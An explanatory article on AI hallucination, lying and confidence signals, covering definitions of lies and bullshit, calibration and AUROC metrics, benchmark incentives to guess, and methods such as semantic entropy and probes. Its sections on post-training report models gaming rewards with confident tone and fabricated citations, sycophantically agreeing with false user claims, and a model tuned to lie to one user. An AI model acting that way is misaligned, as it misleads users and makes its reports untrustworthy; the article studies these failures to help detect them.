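# Telling users when an AI system is likely to be lying or mistaken: confidence signals, uncertainty displays and who should check

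## What is the difference between an AI system that lies and one that is wrong?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. People ask these chatbots factual questions, about medicines or court rulings for instance, and some of the replies are false. A false reply usually reads as smoothly as a true one, so users can't identify it by its tone. Researchers and firms have looked for other ways to show users when to doubt a reply, such as a percentage beside the answer or a detector that reads the program's internal states. Whether these methods work depends partly on why the answer is false.

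In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the lead author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

The reply "03-07" could be wrong for several reasons. The program may have had no usable record of the date and produced a likely-looking one. It may have repeated a mistake from a web page. Or it may give the right date in other conversations and have given a wrong one here, for example because an instruction hidden from the user pushed it that way. A user who asks only once can't tell these cases apart, because the reply looks the same in each. Asking again helps a little. A copied mistake would tend to come back as the same date each time, and these dates differ, so copying is less likely.

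### How the text comes about

The philosopher Fisher (2024) gives a rough account of how a language model produces text. During training, the program assigns each word hundreds or thousands of coordinates that record how it relates to other words. It then uses the text so far to compute which words are likely to come next. After "The dog barks at the", both "cat" and "postman" are good candidates, and a randomising step picks between them. The program adds the chosen word to the text and repeats the procedure. No step checks whether the sentence is true. The program still often produces true sentences because, for example, its training text contains "The capital of France is Paris" far more often than the same sentence with Berlin in it.

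Kalai and colleagues trace false answers to pretraining, the stage in which a model is fitted to the distribution of language in a large body of text. Their analysis applies whatever order the words come out in. They think it is a mistake to blame the word-by-word procedure, because a human speaker also produces one word at a time. After pretraining, developers refine the model in post-training, often hoping to reduce errors. Why confident errors survive that stage needs a separate explanation.

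### Hallucinations and lies

These errors are commonly called "hallucinations", though they have little in common with a person seeing things. Kalai and colleagues use the term for "plausible falsehoods", meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. The term doesn't imply an aim to deceive. Some researchers instead define a hallucination as text that isn't grounded in the training data or the prompt. Taxonomies also separate intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. If a chatbot counts three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", the error is intrinsic, and the user can catch it by rereading the question. The birthday error is extrinsic, so the user can't catch it that way.

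Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, borrow a definition of lying from philosophy, in which a speaker lies by making a statement he believes to be false and intending the hearer to accept it as true. A false statement is therefore not always a lie. Whether a program has beliefs in the human sense is disputed, so they use a testable substitute. They treat a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing pressures it to deceive, provided that its answers to related questions agree. If those answers conflict, they record no belief and so cannot classify the model's statement as a lie.

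Honesty is separate from accuracy, which compares a model's belief with the facts. One example uses the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. Suppose a model states, in order to be believed, either that the rate was above 5% or that it was not.

| The model's answers without pressure | Statement: "above 5%" (true) | Statement: "not above 5%" (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently "above 5%" | Honest and right | Lie |
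| Consistently "not above 5%" | Lie that happens to be true | Honest error |
| In conflict with each other | Right by luck | Failed guess |

A perfect lie detector would flag a lie that happens to be true, but a perfect detector of false answers would not. Most people use "hallucination" to mean honest errors and failed guesses, and a perfect lie detector would miss both.

This scheme is weakest on intent. Ren and colleagues build intent into their scenarios but do not check for it in the model. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that anyone can yet identify a language model's beliefs and goals with much confidence, and suggest that, at worst, there may be no definite answer to what they are. In one of their examples, researchers had tuned a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name was Alice. The model contradicts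 what it tells everyone else, but it is probably carrying out a trained response, much as an opossum plays dead, without aiming to make Alice believe anything in particular. They reserve "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome, as when a poker player bluffs to make an opponent fold.

The distinction makes no practical difference to Alice, who gets the wrong answer either way. A definition for users can therefore leave out intent and count a statement as a lie if the model makes it even though its other answers or internal states indicate that it represents the statement as false. This definition is broader than what Smith, Chughtai and Nanda want to detect, and easier to apply, though still not easy. Smith and colleagues also argue that a prompt can sometimes change what the model represents as true, in which case an apparent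 lie is closer to a sincere mistake. Tests for lying have to account for such cases.

### Bullshit, and the objection to all three words

Some philosophers think that both terms credit a chatbot with too much interest in the truth. They prefer "bullshit", in the technical sense Harry Frankfurt gave it in a 1986 essay. In the passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a lie misrepresents the facts or the speaker's beliefs about them, whereas a bullshitter hides what he is up to and need not deceive anyone about the facts or his beliefs. Fisher gives the example of a visiting politician who tells the locals that the people make their town wonderful. He neither knows nor cares whether this is true, and he doesn't mind whether they believe it, as long as they think he is sincere.

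Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the idea of bullshit to ChatGPT in 2024. In Fisher's account of their argument, bullshit is any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. "Hard" bullshit also involves an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, which "soft" bullshit lacks. They read indifference as the mere absence of an attitude, so a program with no attitudes at all counts as a soft bullshitter, and nobody has to settle whether it has a mind.

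Fisher thinks that calling a language model a bullshitter still assumes it has intentions. A bullshitter is indifferent to the truth of what it says, but on the usual view, saying something requires intentions. Wind in the trees may make a sound like "shhh" without telling anybody to be quiet. If a language model has no intentions either, then calling it a bullshitter is an "anthropomorphising category error". Her objection to "bullshitter" also applies to "hallucination", which suggests that the model perceives things, and to "lie", which suggests that it has beliefs and a plan.

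Her solution is to define "mindless bullshitting" by the system's procedure, without reference to a mind. A system does it when it answers a fact-seeking prompt with a proposition it has not assessed for truth or falsity. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. She knew of no such event. The reply dated it to the summer of 1992 and included details about photographers and a good-natured smile. If the system had checked its draft against an outside source before replying, it would not have been bullshitting by her definition, even if the source was poor and the answer was false.

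"Bullshit" is therefore a fair criticism of how a bare model produces answers, but it applies to an unchecked "Paris" just as much as to the pond. It gives users a reason to be cautious about everything the model produces, without helping them tell which answers need the most caution. For that, the system has to output a signal that varies with whether its answers are true. Whether it can is an empirical question that we can investigate without settling questions about machine minds.

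### Calibration and discrimination

The obvious signal to consider is stated confidence, the certainty a model reports in words or as a number. People often confuse two measures of its quality, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a model is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is the extent to which true answers receive higher confidence than false ones.

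Write $p_i$ for the confidence in answer $i$, as a number between 0 and 1, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, set out two of the standard measures. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $n$ answers into $B$ groups, or bins, of similar confidence. In each bin it takes the gap between the average confidence $\bar{p}_b$ and the share of right answers $\bar{y}_b$, and it weights that gap by the number of answers $n_b$ in the bin:

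$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b\right|$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets its best expected score by reporting its true probability of being right. The algebra is short. If that probability is $q$ and the model reports $p$, the expected score is

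$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term on the right vanishes only when $p = q$, so overstating or understating confidence worsens the score. The second term remains even when the report is honest. Somebody who picks at random among four options and reports 25% confidence each time scores 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues use as their baseline. This guesser is perfectly calibrated, but the reports don't show which guesses were correct.

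Discrimination has its own measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Pair each of the $n_1$ right answers with each of the $n_0$ wrong ones and count how often the right answer has the higher confidence, with a tie worth half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\left(\mathbf{1}[p_i>p_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[p_i=p_j]\right)$$

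Each bracketed condition counts as 1 when it holds and 0 otherwise. An AUROC of 1 means that every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is chance. The AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all doesn't change it, though the ECE may change substantially. For a lie detector, the same formula compares lies with honest answers.

Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get nine right. Model A's stated confidence is 90% on every answer, while Model B's is 99% on the nine right answers and 30% on the wrong one.

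| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence when right | 90% | 99% |
| Confidence when wrong | 90% | 30% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.039 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

Model A's ECE is zero because it reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Model B is off by 0.01 on nine-tenths of its answers and by 0.30 on the remaining tenth, so its ECE is 0.009 + 0.030 = 0.039. B is worse calibrated but much more useful to someone looking for the false answer, because a user who doubts everything below, say, 60% finds it immediately. No threshold helps with A, because all ten answers have the same confidence and the user must either accept them all or reject nine correct answers along with the false one.

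The ECE is somewhat unreliable here anyway, because it depends on how the answers are binned. If all ten of B's answers go into a single bin, the slight underconfidence on the right answers cancels part of the overconfidence on the wrong one, and the ECE drops to 0.021 although no answer has changed. Ten answers is also a very small sample. A bin that holds one answer at 30% confidence must show a gap of at least 0.30 between confidence and accuracy, since the accuracy of a single answer is either 0% or 100%.

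Confidence scores that separate right answers from wrong ones can still mislead users if they are poorly calibrated. A model that reports 99% confidence in every right answer and 98% in every wrong one has an AUROC of 1, the highest possible score for discrimination. Someone with a hundred of its answers could sort them perfectly, but most people who ask a chatbot something have only one answer. If that answer was marked 98%, they would accept it and be wrong.

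### Relying, checking and the parties involved

How users act on an answer is separate from how good the signal is. Overreliance means accepting a wrong AI answer. Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, so distrusting every answer is not appropriate either. A user who rejects all ten of Model A's answers avoids overreliance but loses nine correct answers.

Verification means checking an answer against a source independent of the model that gave it, such as a public record for someone's birthday. Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure is not verification, because the same model produces both replies. A reference in the answer counts as verification only after someone has opened it and found the claim there.

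Three parties can do something about a false answer. The developer trains the model, the deployer offers it to people in a product or service, and the user asks the question and acts on the reply. One company may be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is when it trains a model and offers it through ChatGPT. The two roles can also belong to different companies. For example, Kalai and colleagues put some of their questions to Llama, which Meta developed, through Hugging Face's website.

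Developers, deployers and users have access to different information. A developer can inspect the model's internal states and the probabilities it computes for each word. A deployer who rents a commercial model often cannot, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues point out, and may instead have to ask the model how confident it is. The user has the text, any display the deployer has added, and any outside sources they take the time to consult.

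## Why do language models state false things with confidence?

Kalai and colleagues explain errors such as DeepSeek-V3's wrong birthdays in two steps. Pretraining leaves a model unable to tell the right date from the wrong ones. Developers then compare versions of the model on tests that give a wrong date and "I don't know" the same score, so versions that guess score higher. Training on people's preferences, which their account mostly leaves out, can also make a model overconfident.

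### What pretraining can't teach

Kalai and colleagues compare writing text with judging it. Call a plausible text valid if it contains no errors. Now set a quiz in which half the items are valid texts from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this quiz, because it assigns a probability to every text. Let it mark a text as valid when that probability is above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors and $|\mathcal{V}|$ the number of valid texts. Then

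$$\text{error rate in writing} \;\geq\; 2 \times \text{error rate on the quiz} \;-\; \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} \;-\; \delta$$

If the model marks an error as valid, it gives that error a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so it will write the error at least that often. The same error makes up only $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the quiz, which explains the factor of 2. Valid texts below the threshold also lead to errors. A calibrated model gives all the texts below the threshold about the same total probability as they have in real writing. Each valid text gets very little of that probability, so nearly all of it goes to errors.

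Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model marks every date as an error and gets half the quiz wrong, because half the questions show the right date. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model writes a wrong date 364 times out of 365.

The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration in the probabilities a model gives to whole texts, not in the confidence it states. Pretraining should keep $\delta$ small, because a model hasn't finished training if scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would fit the training text better. A model can escape the bound by replying "I don't know" more often than people do in its training text, which makes $\delta$ large. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. A program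 that answered only from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also estimates how many errors to expect on facts without any pattern, such as birthdays. The method, which goes back to Alan Turing, uses the share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample to approximate the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, about 20% of birthday questions should concern people whose birthdays the text never gives. A pretrained model can be expected to get at least that share wrong.

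The theorem's lower bound for a well-calibrated model is that 20% minus some corrections. With 100 million birthday statements, the corrections total about two percentage points, so the bound is roughly 18%. The corrections exceed 90 points if there are only 10,000 statements, and the theorem then gives no useful lower bound.

The floor also doesn't explain some familiar errors. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version of the argument, gives the example of references to books and articles. These usually appear in several places, such as publishers' pages and CVs, so few should be one-offs, yet models often invent them. The paper suggests that this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Errors in counting letters are similar, because models process text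 in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", which hide the individual letters.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests discourage a model from admitting that it doesn't know a fact. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess has a higher expected score than "I don't know", however small its chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but its rubric may rate "I don't know" below a helpful answer that contains hallucinations. Letting the model search the web doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still scores better on average when the search finds nothing.

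SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, shows the effect on rankings. In results that Kalai and colleagues took from OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, o4-mini was right on 24% of the questions and wrong on 75%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, despite giving nearly three times as many false answers. The GPT-5 model scored lower mainly because it abstained. When Kalai and colleagues ran a similar comparison and told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was right on 21.8% and o4-mini on 20.2%.

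Their remedy is to charge for errors and to state the charge in the question. A right answer earns 1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is a confidence threshold. If the model's chance of being right is $q$, its expected score for answering is

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $q$ exceeds $t$. At $t = 0.75$ a wrong answer costs 3 points (the 2025 preprint misprints this as 2). A model that is 60% sure can then expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 from answering and should abstain. Under ordinary grading it can expect +0.6, so it should guess. A model that is 80% sure can expect +0.2 even with the penalty and should answer.

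Several school and university entrance exams have penalized wrong answers. Stating the penalty in the prompt, which Kalai and colleagues call an "open rubric", is newer, as is doing so in mainstream benchmarks instead of separate hallucination tests. In an experiment that shows why a developer might care, they had each of four models answer every SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed.

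| Model | Accuracy, no rubric | Same, with the check | Score at penalty 1, no rubric | Score at penalty 1, rubric stated | Same, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer who wants the highest accuracy would leave it out. When a penalty is stated, the check raises every model's score. Stating the penalty also helps without the check, most of all for Grok 4.

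### Objections and adoption

This experiment shows which version of a model a developer would prefer under each rule. It doesn't show that accuracy scores caused the guessing, or that models trained under the new rule would guess less. OpenAI's summary of the work says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues admit that ordinary users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test without one is closer to real use. Sorting answers into right, wrong and abstained also provides no category for a useful hedge such as "I would guess".

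In practice, models may not apply the threshold. The four models in the table abstained more as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 they all scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question.

Smaller models do worse at following a confidence threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested twelve versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line to the prompt that restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but the rate fell by less than one percentage point.

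The models might have been unable to estimate how likely they were to be right, so Moon also gave them that probability. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold. Moon then trained one small model, with 7 billion parameters, on the rule, and it still did not follow new thresholds consistently. A large developer might get better results, but announcing a penalty isn't enough by itself.

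Limited use of scores that penalize wrong answers has begun. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score", which Kalai and colleagues describe as +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Under this rule, guessing raises the expected score when confidence is above 50%. The researchers consider this arguably better than plain accuracy, though 50% is too low a bar for questions such as the capacity limit of a lift. Applying the same rule to the SimpleQA results in the GPT-5 system card gives o4-mini −51 points and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4, which reverses their ranking by accuracy.

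### What training on preferences does to confidence

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on examples of good replies and then on human preferences. In the common version, raters compare pairs of replies, a second program called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the language model until its replies get high predicted ratings. If raters prefer a confident tone, the language model learns to sound confident.

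In OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the model's confidence tracked its accuracy on multiple-choice questions closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards (plots reprinted by Kalai and colleagues). Confidence here means the probability the model computes for each of the answer letters A to D. Zhou and colleagues (2024) reported that raters disliked hedged answers, which may explain the change. Reward models appear to learn this preference. Leng and colleagues, cited in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026), found that reward models often give higher scores to confident replies whether or not they are correct. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) treats the outcome as reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task the score is meant to measure.

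Later measurements mostly agree with the GPT-4 plots. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the pretrained and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average and worsened the ECE by 0.131. Putting the question in chat format added another 0.027. The effect on ECE varied widely between models. Without the chat format, post-training raised the ECE of Llama 3.1 70B from 0.057 to 0.080 and that of Gemma 3 4B from 0.062 to 0.384.

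That comparison treats all of post-training as one step. Moon measured the stages separately in four open models and found that overconfidence, the average probability a model gave its chosen option minus its accuracy, was 9.3 points higher after preference training than after training on example replies alone. This is the most direct evidence that preference training is responsible, although Moon compared released models and did not vary the training. The harm may be partly reversible. Moon notes that in 2022 Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback looked miscalibrated until the researchers tuned a single "temperature" setting, which makes all the probabilities more or less extreme. That suggests the training had mostly made the probabilities too extreme and had done less to change their order.

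Other kinds of post-training have different effects. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained one 7-billion-parameter model in several ways on the same maths problems. One version was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers and no human raters. Before this version began its working, its confidence was worse than chance at predicting which problems it would solve, with an average AUROC of 0.32, against 0.59 for the original model. Its confidence after the working was useful for choosing answers. The most common answer among the most confident tenth of its solutions was correct 62.8% of the time, against 57.4% for the most common answer among all its solutions. Post-training therefore doesn't always make confidence less useful, at least in mathematics, where a program can check the result.

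Post-training may affect how often a model makes things up as well as how sure it sounds. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models and slightly reduced it in the pretrained ones. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the increase.

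Naboulsi also built an evaluator that judged citations only by their surface features, without checking whether the works existed. It preferred the post-trained output 86% of the time, because that output cited more. Reward hacking would produce this pattern, but so would following instructions, since the user asks for sources and the model supplies some. Naboulsi had also predicted that the rise would be largest where fabrication was most tempting, but it wasn't. His verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven", because only an experiment that changes the reward during training could settle the question.

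### Confidence in its own answers

Users often respond to a doubtful answer by asking the chatbot whether it is sure. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the reply depends on who appears to have given the answer. Each turn in a chat is labelled as coming from the user or the assistant, which is the model. They placed a candidate answer to a question in either the assistant's turn or the user's, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. They measured confidence in three ways: from the probability of the word "true", as a percentage, and on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high".

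Six open models tested on MMLU were, on average, more confident in an answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn. The average increase was 15.8 points for the "true" probability, 18.1 for percentages and 26.8 for the verbal scale. The increase varied widely between models. On the verbal scale, it was 2.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 46.1 for Qwen3 30B. For GPT-5.2, a commercial model, the increases were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points on the same three measures. The effect also appeared in questions without answer options and in school mathematics, though it was usually smaller.

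Most of the extra confidence is error. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each question's four options separately, so a consistent model's confidences would add up to 100%. The totals ranged from 135% to 243% when the options came from the user, and from 198% to 315% when the options came from the assistant. Confidence rose for wrong options as well as right ones.

They call this an "ownership bias" and suggest that a model trusts an answer because it assumes it would otherwise have produced a different one. That may be right, but the multiple-choice test presented each of the four options as the model's own answer, including ones it would never have picked. The test varies the label on the turn, and that seems to be enough to produce the bias.

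Users can also paste the answer into a message of their own and ask how likely it is to be correct. In these tests, that reduced overconfidence without any retraining, but it doesn't verify the answer.

### Agreeing with the user

Language models sometimes give false answers even when they have the facts. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research* attributes sycophancy, a systematic tendency to agree with users and avoid contradicting them, to training on human feedback. Suppose a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks when it became so. A sycophantic model gives a year, even though it names Canberra when asked for the capital. Australia's capital appears many times in any large body of text, so the floor for one-off facts doesn't apply. Giving credit for "I don't know" wouldn't help much either, because the model already has the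 answer.

Under the definition for users given earlier, the reply about Sydney is a lie because it contradicts the model's other answers, unless the user's claim changed what the model represents as true. A confidence score that tracks gaps in knowledge could easily fail to flag this reply. The risk is greatest when people most want criticism, such as when a researcher presents an interpretation of data and asks what is wrong with it.

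Sycophancy seems to conflict with the ownership bias, since a sycophantic model should be more confident in the user's answer than in its own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues take their result as evidence that sycophancy is not the main influence on confidence. But their prompts placed an answer in the user's turn without having the user claim to believe it. A user who pastes in an answer and adds "I'm fairly sure this is right" may well lose the benefit of putting it in their own turn.

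## How can a model's confidence in an answer be measured and improved?

A language model computes a probability for every word it writes, so using these probabilities to measure its confidence takes almost no extra computation. Other methods involve asking the model about its answer, comparing several answers to the same question, or reading the model's internal states. Deployers often see only the text, so they can't use methods that require the probabilities or internal states.

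| Method | Access needed | Extra work for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The model's probabilities | None |
| P(True) | The model's probabilities | One short query |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few more words |
| Agreement among samples | Text only | Three to ten more answers, plus comparing them |
| Classifier on internal states | Internal states, and marked answers for training | Very little after training |

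### Token probabilities

A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Multiplying the tokens' probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. This probability shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often use an average per token instead.

Both figures mix uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the wording. A model that is confident about the capital of France may divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris", leaving each with a modest share. Adding up the probabilities of the paraphrases works for simple claims, but Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, point out that complex claims have too many paraphrases. Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem because each answer is a single letter.

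When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the token probabilities of its final answer can also overstate how likely that answer is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested such a model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one passage. The average token probability of the final answer had an AUROC of 0.72, the best of the seven setups compared, but it was poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.36. The model had usually settled on an answer during its reasoning, so it wrote that answer with near certainty even when it was wrong. On maths problems the AUROC was 0.52, barely above chance.

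### Asking the model whether its answer is true

P(True) avoids the wording problem by asking the model to make one choice. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "(A)". When P(True) was above 50% for their largest model, its answer was far more likely to be right than its answers in general.

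Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and tended to sit near 50%. Adding twenty examples with the correct verdicts improved calibration more than AUROC. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped, but less for long answers such as computer programs. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them. A model's own errors are harder for it to spot because it produced them only if they looked plausible.

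The method seems to work better with newer models. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash to give the same judgement as a number, which requires only text. On 99 trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.96 for Sonnet and 0.92 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek was underconfident: its stated confidence averaged 78%, but 91% of its answers were right. These figures are rough because the models made only eight and nine errors respectively.

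### Stated confidence

A model can also state its confidence as a number along with its answer. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to do this for arithmetic. They gave it about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions with its own answers, and labelled each answer with GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question. They then tested it on other types of question.

The training carried over only partly. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, the stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220 (lower is better), compared with 0.374 for token probabilities and 0.341 for reporting the same confidence every time. On multiplication and division, the stated confidence scored 0.155, no better than reporting the same confidence every time (0.153) and worse than token probabilities (0.104).

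In 2023 Tian and colleagues reported that models trained on human feedback could state their confidence without special training, and that this stated confidence was better calibrated than the models' token probabilities. Later work has shown that the stated values tend to bunch together. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on maths problems for *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Fewer than 5% of the responses came with a confidence below 50%, and wrong answers also got high values.

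The confidence a model reports also depends on how someone asks for it. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and either reworded the request or asked for the chance that the answer was wrong. These changes moved confidence by 4 to 8 points on average and moved between 4% and 9% of the answers across an 80% threshold. A product that flags answers below 80% would therefore flag different answers depending on the wording of a prompt that its users never see.

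### Agreement and semantic entropy

One way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times, which requires no special access. A model with no record of a fact tends to give different answers, as DeepSeek-V3 did when asked for Kalai's birthday. Dates are easy to compare, but sentences are harder because two can have the same meaning and few words in common.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by grouping answers by meaning. They sampled ten answers to each question and had a second language model judge whether one answer implied another. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. If group $k$ holds a share $s_k$ of the answers, the semantic entropy is

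$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_k s_k \ln s_k$$

This version works from text alone. The standard version weights the answers by their token probabilities and performs about equally well.

Suppose that someone asks which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. Six of the ten answers name KRAS G12C, which is correct, three name KRAS G12D and one names something else. The entropy is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.90$$

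in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten different answers would give $\ln 10$, or about 2.30, and ten identical ones would give 0.

The entropy is also 0 when all ten answers are identical and wrong. A misconception copied from the training text tends to recur in every answer, so it scores the same as a fact the model has right. Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that another run could easily have produced something different. They exclude consistent mistakes and lies. The entropy also describes the question rather than any particular answer, so a user who received the odd tenth answer about sotorasib would see the same 0.90 as a user who received the correct one.

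Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across six open models and five sets of questions, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy without grouping answers by meaning, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal states. The grouping is sometimes wrong. On a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the method counted "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and flagged a correct reply.

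This ranking may be reversed in newer models. Farquhar and colleagues noticed that P(True) seemed to improve with model size. In the tests by Meyer and colleagues, agreement with three further answers had an AUROC of 0.77 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for Sonnet, while the confidence stated with the answer reached 0.96 and 0.94. The gap is partly due to their crude agreement measure, which matched answers by wording and, with three samples, had only four possible scores. But for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, all three samples agreed with the wrong answer, so grouping them by meaning would not have changed the scores.

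Samples also agree when they all rely on the same false source. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, used a language model to insert plausible errors into passages that accompany quiz questions, then sampled fifteen answers to each question from three open models. On some questions that the models had mostly answered correctly without a passage, they gave mostly wrong answers with the altered passages, and their uncertainty stayed low. A chatbot that searches the web could likewise give the same false answer in every sample if it read the same inaccurate page each time.

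### Classifiers that predict errors

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called hidden states or activations. Researchers can record these for answers they have already marked right or wrong, and train a small program to predict the mark. In its simplest form this program, known as a probe, computes a weighted sum of the numbers. (Probes that look for lies use the same technique with different labels.)

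Kadavath and colleagues built an earlier predictor similar to these probes, called P(IK), for "I know". It predicts from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. They sampled thirty answers to each trivia question and trained the model, with an extra output added, to predict the share that were right. The AUROC was 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on a story-completion task. Adding examples of that task and two others to the training raised the story-completion AUROC to 0.853. It also raised the AUROC on school maths problems from 0.624 to 0.752, although neither version had trained on those problems.

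Later classifiers have had the same trouble with unfamiliar questions. The classifier that Farquhar and colleagues used for comparison did worse on sets of questions it had not trained on. Damani and colleagues trained a probe on HotpotQA, and its ECE rose from 0.10 on that set to an average of 0.38 on six others. Its AUROC was 0.55 on HotpotQA and 0.53 elsewhere, so it could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones even on HotpotQA, where it was fairly well calibrated.

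They also trained an entire second language model to grade the first one's answers, which takes much more compute. The second model reached an AUROC of 0.78 on maths, which it was trained on, and 0.55 on other subjects.

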